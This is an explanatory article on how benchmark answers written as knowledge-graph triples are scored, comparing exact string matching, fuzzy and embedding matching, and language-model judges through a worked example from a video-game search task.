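# Scoring answers against a ground-truth knowledge graph: language-model judges compared with exact matching

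## Knowledge graphs, reference answers and language-model judges

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which nodes stand for things and labelled links stand for the relations between them. Some makers of AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) use these graphs as answer keys. They write the correct answer to a research question as a set of small facts, have the system under test put its own answer into the same form, and count how many facts the two have in common. The count depends on how they decide whether two facts are the same. A simple program can compare the words letter by letter, which is called exact matching, or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read both graphs and judge whether the information agrees.

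### Triples and graphs

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) dates the modern use of the term "knowledge graph" to 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. People still dispute the exact definition. The paper uses a broad one, a graph of data for gathering and conveying knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges.

The smallest unit of such a graph is the triple, one fact in the form head, relation, tail. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a specification from W3C, the web's main standards body, calls these parts subject, predicate and object. It defines a graph as a set of triples, so their order doesn't matter and repeating a triple adds nothing.

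*VibeSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI search from teams at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu and at UniPat AI, includes a task about choosing a video game. Here are five triples from its answer key, with the relations in lower case:

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom Come: Deliverance II | developed by | Warhorse Studios |
| Kingdom Come: Deliverance II | min GPU | GTX 1060 |
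| Warhorse Studios | uses engine | CryEngine V |
| Kingdom Come: Deliverance II | Steam original price | $59.99 |
| CryEngine V | engine licensing type | Third-party Licensed |

Warhorse Studios is the tail of one triple and the head of another, so a reader can follow the links from the game to its studio, then to the engine (the software on which developers build a game), and then to the engine's licence. The full ground-truth graph for this task, which is the set of triples that the benchmark's makers accept as the correct answer, has 229 triples over 108 nodes. The predicted graph is the set of triples that the system under test outputs.

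Database designers usually start by fixing a schema, a plan of which kinds of things and relations the data may contain. Hogan and colleagues use an imaginary tourist board in Chile to show how this can cause problems. The board sets up a table of events with columns for name, venue, type, start and end, then has to rebuild it repeatedly because some events have names in several languages, some have several venues and some have no known end date. With a graph, the board could add any relation between any two entities when needed and leave out links it knew nothing about. A schema-free graph has no fixed list of relations. The game graph has 14 different relations, while another ground-truth graph in *VibeSearchBench*, on the history of calculus and analysis, has 112 in 349 triples.

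### The search task and its answer key

Most earlier search benchmarks gave the agent (a language model that can run searches and open web pages by itself) a complete question and a fixed form for the answer, such as a table with its columns already named. *VibeSearchBench* tests vaguer searches, in which people discover what they want as they go along. In each of its 200 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, the agent talks to a simulated user, a second language model that follows a script to reveal the user's needs in stages.

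The script for the game task has ten stages and describes a freelance graphic designer who reviews games on TikTok. The user first asks for some good new games. After the agent recommends a few, the user adds that they must be from 2025, and then that they must have a Platinum or Gold award on Steam, the online games shop. Later stages cover prices, graphics cards, in-app purchases and engines. The user reveals two later conditions, both about the developer's art department, only if the agent asks about such matters.

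After the conversation, the agent receives a final prompt to turn its findings into a list of triples. The prompt specifies the three fields and a limit of one fact per triple, but includes no list of names or relations to choose from. The agent's list must include the findings of every turn, even items that a later condition ruled out, so the answer to a request for a few games can contain 229 facts. Ground-truth graphs in the benchmark average about 298 triples, with an average of 374 for professional topics and 223 for everyday ones.

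More than 60 paid experts produced the tasks, at roughly $300 per task that passed inspection and $60,000 in total. For each task, an annotator invented a plausible search, acted it out with an AI assistant, and built a graph to fit both the purpose of the search and the information it eventually found. Two other experts in the field then independently checked the facts in the graph, the realism of the search, and the fit between script and graph. The task went back to its annotator unless both approved.

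The review missed a probable error in the game script. The user says "I want to filter out 3A and 2A games" (large and mid-sized productions), but the condition for the next stage is a list of only such games, so the user probably meant "filter for". An agent that took the line literally would drop Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, which has the scale "AA" in the ground-truth graph, just before the user asks about studios and engines. The reviewers' checklist also covers whether the graph's facts are correct but not whether the graph is complete, which matters for the scores.

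### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the predicted triples that are correct. Recall is the share of the ground-truth triples that the system found. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

precision = correct predicted triples ÷ all predicted triples

recall = ground-truth triples found ÷ all ground-truth triples

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

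These are standard measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists all three among the scores on another benchmark for research agents.

If the ground-truth graph has ten triples and a system returns eight, six of which match, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. If another system returns 300 triples that include all ten correct ones, its recall is 1, but its precision is only 10/300, and its F1 is about 0.06. F1 penalizes the 290 wrong triples much more than an ordinary average of precision and recall, which would be about 0.52.

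A fact counts as correct here only if it is in the answer key. If an agent reports a true fact that the annotator left out, its precision falls as much as if it had made the fact up. The score is the same whether the user never asked for the fact, which makes the penalty fair, or the annotator overlooked something relevant, which makes it unfair.

*VibeSearchBench* adapts the formulas to a language-model judge. A ground-truth triple is covered, and counts towards recall, if the judge finds its information in one predicted triple or several combined. A predicted triple counts towards precision if it helps to cover at least one ground-truth triple. The two counts can differ, because two predicted triples that jointly supply one ground-truth fact add two to the precision count and one to the recall count.

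### Why comparing strings is hard

In the W3C standard, graphs can refer to things by identifiers that are unique across the whole web. If two graphs use the same identifier for Warhorse Studios, a program can tell that they mean the same company. The agents in *VibeSearchBench* instead write free text, and they never see the wording of the answer key. An agent that has found the right engine might write (Warhorse Studios, uses engine, CryEngine V), (Warhorse, game engine, CryEngine 5) or, with the link reversed, (CryEngine V, used by, Warhorse Studios). Even specialists label links differently. Hogan and colleagues use the label "venue" but mention naming conventions that prefer "has venue".

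Small differences in wording add up, because exact matching requires the head, the relation and the tail all to agree. If an agent had a 70% chance of using the answer key's wording for each part, independently of the others, only about 34% of its true triples would match (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The names in the answer key are also sometimes inconsistent. In the published excerpt of the benchmark's game graph, one triple ends in "27th D.I.C.E. Awards Outstanding Achievement in Art Direction" and another begins with "27th D.I.C.E. Awards Art Direction". These are evidently the same award, but a program that compares strings treats them as unrelated nodes.

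Some answers differ from the answer key in structure as well as wording. In a task on industrial policy, the key links the topic "Evolution of Industrial Policy" to a heading, "Theoretical Foundations of Industrial Policy". The tested models instead linked industrial policy directly to a particular theory, market failure. The benchmark's makers accept that the models' version is factually correct and object only to its structure. A list of synonyms would not make these two triples match, and perhaps they should not match, since the ground-truth triple records how an expert arranged the subject more than a fact about the world.

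### Entailment

One can check whether the predicted graph entails the ground-truth triple, instead of whether two triples have the same words. In W3C's definition, graph A entails graph B if B is true in every possible state of the world in which A is true. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026) notes that stronger assumptions about what the terms in a graph mean generally yield more entailments. Researchers who study inference in ordinary language have long used a softer standard. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) cites annotation guidelines that accept an inference if it is very probable, even if it is not certain. Even under this standard, a true statement can be labeled "not entailed" if the given text does not establish it. In one of the survey's examples, the text says that Boris Becker used to play professional tennis for Germany, which does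 not establish that he is a Wimbledon champion. The strict and softer standards can give different results for a graph. If Warhorse Studios developed Kingdom Come: Deliverance II and uses CryEngine V, then the game very probably runs on CryEngine V, but this does not strictly follow, because a studio can use two engines.

### Language-model judges

Few people would want to write rules for every such case by hand, so benchmark makers leave the decision to a language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines this practice as using large language models (LLMs) to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain that an LLM judge receives an item to evaluate, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and can return a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In *VibeSearchBench*,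 the item is the predicted graph and the reference is a batch of ground-truth triples. The judge marks each ground-truth triple as covered or not and names the predicted triples that support its verdict. It generates the verdict as text, as it would answer any other question, without using a separate logic program. Li and colleagues warn that the wording of the prompt often affects the outcome.

The verdict also depends on what the judge compares the answer with. Suppose a predicted graph gives the Steam price of Kingdom Come: Deliverance II as $49.99. A judge using the ground-truth graph should reject this, because the graph has $59.99. A judge using a source text, such as the game's shop page, should accept it if the page shows $49.99 that day. A judge with neither can use only what it retained about the game from training. Li and colleagues note that a reference gives the judge a well-defined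 standard but limits the evaluation to the quality and variety of the reference data, while judging without one works poorly in fields where the model has little knowledge.

References seem to help judges. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a method that has the judge match answers to a strong reference reached an average accuracy of 77.7% across 11 judge models, against 72.3% for a baseline without references. Another reference-based method in the paper raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and *Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such conflicts could arise with the game graph, which contains many prices, awards and software versions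 that change after a model's training ends.

Exact matching mostly errs by rejecting correct facts that are worded differently from the reference. An LLM judge can make that mistake too, but it can also credit a fact that the predicted graph does not contain, because the fact is probable or because the judge learned it in training. An F1 score from a graph benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the scoring method counts as the same fact and how often the method errs.

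## Exact matching and its looser variants

String-comparison methods count how many predicted triples match a ground-truth triple. They differ in how much variation in wording they allow.

### Identical triples

Exact matching counts only triples that appear in both graphs, character for character. False rejections are common, since writing "CryEngine 5" instead of "CryEngine V" causes one. False acceptances are rare but can happen when two things share a name. Capcom released a game called Resident Evil 4 in 2005 and a remake with the same title in 2023. If the key refers to the remake and the agent looked up the original, (Resident Evil 4, developed by, Capcom) still matches.

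### Normalised names and synonym lists

Normalised matching standardises the text in both graphs before comparing them. It changes everything to lower case, strips punctuation and replaces known aliases with one standard name. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, used this method on club memberships that language models had extracted from old social registers, which are printed directories of elite families. In both the predicted and the ground-truth graphs, their program removed details in brackets and used a dictionary to expand abbreviations, such as "Assn" to "Association".

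Relations need a list of synonyms as well. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, tested a system on 500 relations from DocRED, a collection of annotated documents with 96 permitted relation types. The scoring program tries four tests on each predicted relation:

1. It translates any code from the Wikidata database into a name, such as P131 into "located_in_admin".
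2. It compares the two names after standardising case and underscores.
3. It checks whether one name contains the other, or whether they share a significant word of at least four letters.
4. It looks for them in a dictionary of 25 groups of related relations.

Jourlin compiled the dictionary by hand from about 150 errors of the system's first version that seemed recoverable. Some of its synonym groups are very loose. One contains "spouse", "mother" and "father", so a system that mistook a man's mother for his wife could get credit. Another contains both "located_in_admin" and "contains_admin", which are opposites. The shared-word test, read literally, would also accept "date of death" for "date of birth", because they share the four-letter word "date". The method can still reject a correct answer when a synonym is missing from the dictionary. For example, "powered by" and "uses engine" can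 express the same fact about a game, but they share no word.

The system's F1 rose from 0.26 in the first version to 0.70 in the third, which introduced both the dictionary and a better prompt, so some of the improvement may come from more lenient marking. Jourlin also tried grouping the relations automatically, according to which ones the system confused. The automatic groups captured more of the confusions than the manual ones, but one of them combined "capital_of", "date_of_birth" and "religion", which are not synonyms.

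Benchmark makers can instead list every acceptable wording and require an exact match with one of them. *BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021) did this for open information extraction, which means pulling triples out of sentences without a fixed list of relations. For 300 English sentences, it lists 136,357 acceptable triples, which express only 1,350 distinct facts. An earlier benchmark had 783 triples for the same sentences. The work took each of two annotators 80 hours, even though the sentences limited the possible wordings. At that pace, the roughly 60,000 ground-truth triples in *VibeSearchBench* would take about 7,000 annotator hours, and agents that write free text after searching the web would still produce wordings that nobody had listed.

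### Substrings, shared words and edit distance

A substring rule accepts two names if one contains the other. Cai and O'Connor used one for club names, because language models sometimes shortened a long name or added a detail to it. After removing spaces and punctuation, their program accepts a pair if the names are identical, or if both have more than ten characters and one contains the other. It also accepts known abbreviations, such as "Byo" for the city of Bulawayo. For people, titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" must be correct if they appear in the text. The researchers reviewed 150 pairs by hand in each of their datasets and found that the rules worked consistently.

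The minimum length prevents very short names from matching everything, but "Country Club" has eleven letters and would match any longer name that contains it. The same rule would accept "Kingdom Come: Deliverance" for "Kingdom Come: Deliverance II", which is a different game. It would also reject a long name with one wrong letter in the middle. Such small misspellings made up 67% of the false positives that Cai and O'Connor sampled from the Denver register. Whether these rejections are fair depends on what the score is for. A misspelled club name is harmless if the score measures whether the model found the membership, but a sociologist counting clubs would count one that never existed.

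Some scorers give partial credit for shared words. *CaRB* (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019) compares the words in each part of a predicted triple with those in the corresponding part of the reference. Gashteovski and colleagues use a sentence about a senator to show how this can go wrong. The senator is confident of having "sufficient votes to block such a measure with procedural actions". A triple that ends in "sufficient votes" gets precision 1.00 and recall 0.50. A triple that ends in "sufficient actions" gets the same scores, although the senator has votes, not actions.

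Edit distance is the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Programs usually convert it, or a close relative, into a percentage of similarity. Saki Norouzi, Barua and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology Population using LLMs*, used measures of this kind to check triples about people in the historical slave trade. They compared strings in four ways:

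- by overall similarity of characters;
- by a version of this that allows for different word order;
- by Jaro-Winkler similarity, which favours strings that begin alike;
- by the words they share, with more weight on rare words.

A ground-truth triple counted as found if an extracted triple reached 80% on any of the four measures. This tolerates typing errors and a missing middle initial, which was the most common variation in the data, but the result in each case depends on the most lenient measure.

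Comparing characters works badly for numbers and dates, where a single digit can make an answer wrong. One person in the study, Joseph Vance Lewis, was born on December 25, 1853. A prediction of December 25, 1858 matches 16 of the 17 characters, a similarity of about 94%. In the game graph, "GTX 1070" is 87.5% similar to "GTX 1060", though they are different graphics cards. But "mid-sized" would fail to match "AA", a games industry label for mid-sized productions, because the two share no letters.

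### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The scoring program treats each list as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It accepts a pair if the cosine reaches a chosen threshold.

Zeng, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *LEC-KG*, allowed for variation in names but not in relations. When they let a language model choose its own relations while building a graph from Chinese reports on the United Nations' development goals, it produced more than 200, including "locatedIn", "situatedAt" and "withinRegionOf" for the same relation. They reduced these to 89 standard types and required the predicted type to match. For names, they used exact matching alongside embeddings with a threshold of 0.85.

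Yue (2025), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation in Software Engineering Standards*, instead joined the head, relation and tail into one string and compared whole triples. Yue scored the same graphs at 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 and plotted precision, recall and F1 at each. The results depended on the threshold. For example, an older extraction program had better recall than the language model, but the gap narrowed above 0.5. Yue observed that matches became "highly trustworthy" from about 0.6, but gave no error rate for them.

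Comparing whole triples can hide a serious error in one part. (Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, minimum GPU, GTX 1060) and (Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, recommended GPU, GTX 1060) differ by one word that matters to a buyer, but embedding models tend to place "minimum" and "recommended" close together because people use them in similar contexts. Reversing the roles in a statement can cause the same problem. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence in which Renzo Furlan beats Thomas Johansson in a tennis final with one in which Johansson beats Furlan. Two embedding models gave the pair similarity scores of 0.94 and 0.99, well above the threshold in *LEC-KG*. False rejections are most likely with local abbreviations and jargon. For example, a model may not place "Byo" near "Bulawayo" if the abbreviation was rare in its training data.

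No single threshold suits every case. Arumugam and colleagues use 0.65 to align individual names, while Zeng and colleagues use 0.85 and Yue suggests 0.6 for whole triples. Embedding models spread their scores differently, so a threshold that works with one may be too strict or too lax with another.

The choice of measure can also change which system scores higher. *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (2024) scores the same predicted graphs with an embedding measure and two measures of word overlap. On one dataset, the system KGGen beats another system, iText2KG, on the embedding measure, with an F1 of 0.500 against 0.494, but scores lower on both word-overlap measures, with 0.315 against 0.350 on one and 0.272 against 0.286 on the other.

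### One-to-one assignment

With looser matching, unlike exact matching of sets, several predicted triples can match the same ground-truth triple. Suppose an agent states the fact about Warhorse's engine in five different wordings and finds nothing else. If all five count as correct, its precision is 1. One-to-one assignment allows each triple, predicted or ground-truth, at most one match, so only one of the five counts and precision falls to 0.2. This rule also stops one vague triple from matching several facts. Without it, a prediction that someone belongs to "Country Club" could count as finding all three of that person's country clubs.

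The program has to choose which triples to pair, and its choice can affect the score. Suppose two predicted triples have these similarities to two ground-truth triples, and the threshold is 0.6:

| | Predicted triple 1 | Predicted triple 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth triple A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ground-truth triple B | 0.75 | 0.30 |

A greedy program, such as Yue's, takes the best pair first, A with 1, which leaves B with 2 at only 0.30, so it finds one match. A program that considers all the pairings together would choose A with 2 and B with 1, and find two. Greedy matching in an arbitrary order is worse, because a poor pair can use up a triple before the program considers a better partner. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this flaw in the scorer of an earlier extraction benchmark, OIE2016.

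*CaRB* argues that strict one-to-one matching is unfair to a system that packs two facts into one triple. For the sentence "I ate an apple and an orange", the reference has one triple for each fruit. Under OIE2016, a system that returns (I, ate, an apple and an orange) gets a recall of 0.5, the same as a system that leaves out the orange. *CaRB* lets one predicted triple match several reference triples when it calculates recall, so the first system's recall rises to 1, while its precision falls to 0.57. But the system that left out the orange now gets a recall of 0.87, because "I", "ate" and "an" are three of the four words in the missing triple. *BenchIE* avoids this partial credit by returning to exact matches, and it rewards each fact only once, however many wordings a system produces.

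Researchers had earlier used one-to-one matching to compare graphs of sentence meaning, where nodes have arbitrary labels such as *a* and *b*. *Smatch* (Cai and Knight, 2013) pairs up the nodes of two graphs in the way that gives the highest F1. Its graph for "the boy wants to go" has six triples and its graph for "the boy wants the football" has five. The best of the six possible pairings makes four triples agree, for an F1 of 0.73. Larger graphs have too many pairings to try, so the program starts with one and improves it by small changes. It found the best score for 66.5% of 200 pairs of graphs from a single random start, and for all of them with a more sensible start and four random restarts. *SemBleu* (Song and Gildea, 2019) nevertheless criticised the method for its search errors and proposed a measure that needs no search. *Smatch++* (2023) notes that researchers have also used Smatch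 for other kinds of semantic graph.

### Where exact matching works well

Exact matching works well when the names and relations are fixed. The social registers contain only one relation, membership, and the book supplies the names. DocRED has a closed list of relations, which the prompt can include. A benchmark whose answers are database identifiers hardly needs anything looser.

Exact matching also has practical advantages over a language-model judge. The same two graphs always get the same score, even years later, when a commercial judge model may no longer be available. An ordinary laptop can compare two graphs of 300 triples in well under a second. String comparison also relies only on the answer key, whereas a language model's prior knowledge could override it. Embedding matching keeps some of these advantages, since the same model file gives practically the same numbers each time,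 but it is hard to explain why a particular pair scored 0.86 and not 0.84.

Simple rules are also easier to check and correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the OIE2016 scorer ignored the order of a triple's parts, so (ate, an apple, I) got full marks, and that a system could raise its precision by repeating a word. Their benchmark, which had new reference triples and a new scorer, ranked ClausIE above PropS, reversing the OIE2016 order. They then had people compare the two systems' output on 100 sentences. ClausIE won on 69, PropS won on 15, and the rest were ties, which supported the new ranking.

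Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong triple, so its score is roughly a lower bound on how many of the answer key's facts a system found. But it can undercount some systems more than others. If the annotators wrote "developed by", a model that used the same phrase will score higher than one that found the same facts but wrote "developer", so even the ranking is unreliable when systems can choose their own wording.

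### Facts spread over several triples

Looser wording rules do not help when the predicted graph states a fact in pieces. Suppose the key has (Warhorse Studios, uses engine, CryEngine V), and an agent returns these two triples:

- (Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, developed by, Warhorse Studios)
- (Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, runs on, CryEngine V)

Together, the two predicted triples show that Warhorse uses CryEngine V, but neither does alone, so a method that compares one predicted triple with one ground-truth triple should reject both. Lowering the similarity threshold might let one through, but only because it looks similar, and triples about other studios and engines would pass too. *CaRB*'s recall is more generous, but it still takes the best single match for each reference triple and does not combine two partial ones. To give credit here, a scorer has to check the ground-truth triple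 against the whole predicted graph, as the judge in *VibeSearchBench* does.

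## The four ways a judge can count a fact as covered

The makers of *VibeSearchBench* list four conditions, and a ground-truth triple counts as covered if it meets any of them:

1. Direct match: one predicted triple expresses the same information.
2. Subsumption: one predicted triple expresses the same information and more.
3. Collective coverage: several predicted triples together supply the information.
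4. Compositional derivation: several predicted triples form a chain from which the fact follows, using relations that are explicitly present in the predicted graph.

### From verdicts to scores

A program splits the ground-truth triples into batches, which the judge processes in parallel to save time. With 20 triples per batch, for example, the game graph's 229 triples would make 12 batches. For each covered triple, the judge lists the supporting triples, which are the predicted triples that contributed to the coverage.

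Let G be the set of ground-truth triples, P the set of predicted triples, and S(g) the set of predicted triples that the judge names in support of a ground-truth triple g. S(g) is empty if g is not covered. Recall and precision are then:

recall = number of covered triples in G ÷ number of triples in G

precision = number of triples in P that belong to at least one S(g) ÷ number of triples in P

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as usual.

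A predicted triple counts once towards precision, however many ground-truth triples it supports. The program can't calculate precision until the judge has finished every batch, because a triple that supports nothing in one batch may support something in another.

According to the appendix of *VibeSearchBench*, the judge's prompt includes detailed criteria, warnings about common errors and worked examples. But the table meant for this prompt contains the extraction prompt, which is the agent's instructions for writing its triples. The paper therefore gives the four conditions without showing how the judge should apply them to difficult cases.

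### A worked example

These six ground-truth triples come from the benchmark's game graph, with some names shortened. KCD II stands for Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, and the D.I.C.E. Awards are annual prizes for video games.

| | Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | KCD II | developed by | Warhorse Studios |
| g2 | KCD II | Steam original price | $59.99 |
| g3 | Warhorse Studios | uses engine | CryEngine V |
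| g4 | 27th D.I.C.E. art award | held at | Aria Resort and Casino, Las Vegas |
| g5 | KCD II | min GPU | GTX 1060 |
| g6 | KCD II | scale | AA |

The predicted graph is invented, so that each of the four conditions applies once:

| | Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2 | developer | Warhorse Studios |
| p2 | KCD II | Steam price | $59.99 at its February 2025 release |
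| p3 | 27th D.I.C.E. art award | venue | Aria Resort and Casino |
| p4 | Aria Resort and Casino | city | Las Vegas |
| p5 | KCD II | built with | CryEngine V |
| p6 | KCD II | recommended GPU | RTX 4070 |
| p7 | KCD II | composer | Jan Valta |

p1 is a direct match for g1 in different words. p2 subsumes g2, because it gives the price and adds a date. p3 gives the hotel where the ceremony took place and p4 gives the city, so together they cover g4. p1 and p5 form a chain: Warhorse developed the game, the game was built with CryEngine V, and so Warhorse uses CryEngine V, which is g3.

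The predicted triples don't cover the other two ground-truth triples, g5 and g6. The agent gave the recommended graphics card but not the minimum one (g5), and it left out the game's scale (g6). Recall is therefore 4/6. Five of the seven predicted triples support at least one ground-truth triple, so precision is 5/7 and F1 is 40/58, or 0.690.

Exact matching gives the same graph a score of 0, since no predicted triple has the same three strings as a ground-truth triple. Normalised matching can match p1 if its lists treat "2" as "II" and "developer" as "developed by". It still rejects p2 and p3, because their tails differ from those in the ground truth.

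A language model can also judge triples in pairs. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), a program calculates the edit distance between every predicted triple and every ground-truth triple, and uses those distances to find the best overall one-to-one pairing. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then decides whether the two triples in each pair mean the same thing. Such a judge would accept p1 for g1, and also p2 for g2 if it treated the date as a harmless detail. It would miss g3 because no single predicted triple states it.

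| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |
| Normalised matching | 1/7 | 1/6 | 0.154 |
| Pairwise judge | 2/7 | 2/6 | 0.308 |
| Coverage | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.690 |

The coverage score is more than double the pairwise judge's because the agent spread two of the six facts, the studio's engine and the award's venue, over two triples each. The gap would be much smaller for an agent that usually put each fact in one triple, as the answer key does.

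Collective coverage and compositional derivation overlap. One could also describe p3 and p4 as a chain from the award to the hotel to the city. The choice of label doesn't affect the score, because both conditions earn the same credit.

### Coverage and logical entailment

Exact matching is the strictest test of entailment under W3C's formal definitions. W3C's most basic kind, simple entailment, does not depend on what names mean. If every node has a name, a graph entails a triple in this sense only when it already contains that triple. Exact-match recall is therefore the share of ground-truth triples that the predicted graph entails under simple entailment.

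Stronger kinds of entailment add assumptions about meaning. For example, a program that interprets decimals as numbers, rather than as unknown strings, can infer a triple ending in "25" from one ending in "25.0". A schema can also declare one relation a special case of another. If it declares "developer" a special case of "developed by", any triple with "developer" entails the same triple with "developed by". This declaration would be enough to infer g1 from p1, once the two names for the game referred to the same node.

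The chain from p1 and p5 to g3 needs its own rule: if a studio developed a game and the game was built with an engine, the studio uses that engine. In a formal system, someone writes this rule down, others can check it, and every correct program draws the same conclusions from it. A language-model judge applies such rules without writing them down, so it can handle relations that nobody foresaw, such as the 112 in the benchmark's graph on the history of calculus. But nobody can inspect all of its rules in advance, and it may apply a rule in one batch and reject it in another.

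MINE, a test introduced in *KGGen* (2025), uses a judge in a similar way. It measures how much of an article a program captures when it turns the text into a graph. A language model extracts 15 facts from the article. For each fact, the scoring program finds the nodes in the graph that are closest in meaning and adds every node within two links of them. A judge then gives 1 if the fact could be inferred from these nodes and their relations alone, and 0 otherwise. This gives the judge less to read, but it can miss a fact if part of the evidence is more than two links from the closest nodes. *VibeSearchBench* sets no limit on the length of a chain.

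A graph can also cover a fact without presenting it well. W3C notes that entailment concerns only whether graphs are true, not whether they suit a particular purpose. The user in the game task asks for an easy-to-read summary for comparing the games. But if the user has to work out each studio's engine from other facts in the graph, the graph gets the same recall as one that states the engine directly.

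### When extra detail changes the claim

Subsumption works in one direction. If the answer key has "CryEngine" and the agent writes "CryEngine V", the more specific prediction covers the key's fact. The reverse should not count, because "CryEngine" could mean an earlier version. Likewise, "under $60" is true of a game that costs $59.99 but does not give its price.

A longer tail can be less specific. Suppose the key has (KCD II, in-app purchases, none) and the agent writes (KCD II, in-app purchases, none that affect combat). The agent's claim is weaker because it would still be true if the game sold costumes, and the user in the game task rejects all games with in-app purchases. The extra words can also contradict the key. A Steam price of "$59.99 after a 15% discount" contains the right number but implies an original price of about $70.

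A judge can test such cases by asking whether the prediction could be true while the ground-truth triple was false. Even p2 passes this test only if we assume the game had no launch discount, since some games are released below their original price. Most people would still accept p2, because the agent would probably have mentioned a discount. But a judge that follows strict logic should reject it, which would lower recall in the worked example from 4/6 to 3/6.

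Other benchmarks give their judges much looser instructions. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), the judge grades answers to factual questions. It accepts an answer that gives only part of the reference answer, or adds to it, if the "key factual content" is accurate. Under that rule, "CryEngine" could pass for "CryEngine V". This may be reasonable when someone wants a short answer, but it would make recall less informative in a benchmark where the user filters games by details.

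### When several triples do not add up

A chain of correct triples can still be invalid. Deep Silver published Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, so an agent might correctly return (KCD II, published by, Deep Silver) and (KCD II, built with, CryEngine V). These have the same structure as the two triples that give the studio's engine, but they do not show that Deep Silver uses CryEngine V, because a publisher may only fund and sell a game. Whether a chain is valid depends on what its relations mean, so a judge that looked only for a path between two names would accept invalid chains.

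| Predicted triples | Possible conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Warhorse developed KCD II; KCD II was built with CryEngine V | Warhorse uses CryEngine V | Yes, in the ordinary sense of the words |
| Deep Silver published KCD II; KCD II was built with CryEngine V | Deep Silver uses CryEngine V | No |
| Bethesda co-developed Oblivion Remastered; Oblivion Remastered was built with Unreal Engine 5 | Bethesda uses Unreal Engine 5 | Probably, but its partner may have done the work with the engine |
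| Gudermann taught Weierstrass; Weierstrass taught Kovalevskaya | Gudermann taught Kovalevskaya | No |

The Bethesda case could arise in practice. The published part of the game graph lists Bethesda Game Studios as a co-developer of The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered and contains the triple (Bethesda Game Studios, uses engine, Unreal Engine 5). An agent could easily report the game's engine but not the studio's. The four conditions do not specify how probable a conclusion must be to count as derived.

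*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), which tests methods for removing facts from language models, has the judge use a scale instead. The judge sees a target triple and a set of other triples, each with a number for how uncertain it is, and scores how well the set supports the target from 0 to 5. A score of 1 means that the right names appear but no relevant path connects them, as in the Deep Silver example. A score of 3 means a moderate path with reasonable certainty, and 5 means a direct match or very strong support through several links. Calculating recall from these scores would require choosing a cutoff, but trying different cutoffs would show how much recall depends on that choice.

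Long chains of merely probable steps are especially risky. If each of three steps is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the conclusion is about 73% likely to be right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A judge that accepts each step because it is very probable can accept a conclusion it would have rejected if it had considered the whole chain at once.

Collective coverage can fail when the predicted triples contain every part of a fact but don't show which parts belong together. Suppose a game comes in a standard edition for $60 and a deluxe edition for $80, and the ground truth includes (standard edition, price, $60). An agent returns four triples with the game as their head, two giving the editions and two giving the prices. Every word of the ground-truth triple appears in the predicted graph, but no triple connects $60 to the standard edition. A reader would guess the right price because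 standard editions usually cost less, but that knowledge comes from outside the graph.

### When the judge needs outside knowledge

Every judge has to use its own knowledge of what words mean, for example that "developer" and "developed by" express the same relation, or that building a game with an engine is a way of using the engine. But it should not supply facts about the world that the agent should have found. If the agent had left out p1 and returned only (KCD II, built with, CryEngine V), the judge could still reach g3 by remembering that Warhorse developed the game, and the agent would get credit for something the judge knew. The fourth condition prevents this by requiring the relations in a chain to already be in the predicted graph.

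The other three conditions do not mention outside knowledge, and knowing what words mean is not always clearly separate from knowing facts about the world. For example, the key also contains the triple (GTX 1060, designed by, Nvidia). An agent might call the card "Nvidia GeForce GTX 1060" without adding a triple about its designer. The name includes the company, but a judge needs to know that Nvidia designs its own chips to infer that it designed this one. Similarly, (CryEngine V, made by, Crytek) suggests that Warhorse licenses the engine from another company, but only to a judge that knows Crytek and Warhorse are separate firms.

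Researchers who study entailment in ordinary language allow some background knowledge. Under the guidelines for NIST's *6th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2010*, a text may entail a statement with the help of the reader's background knowledge, but that knowledge must not entail the statement by itself.

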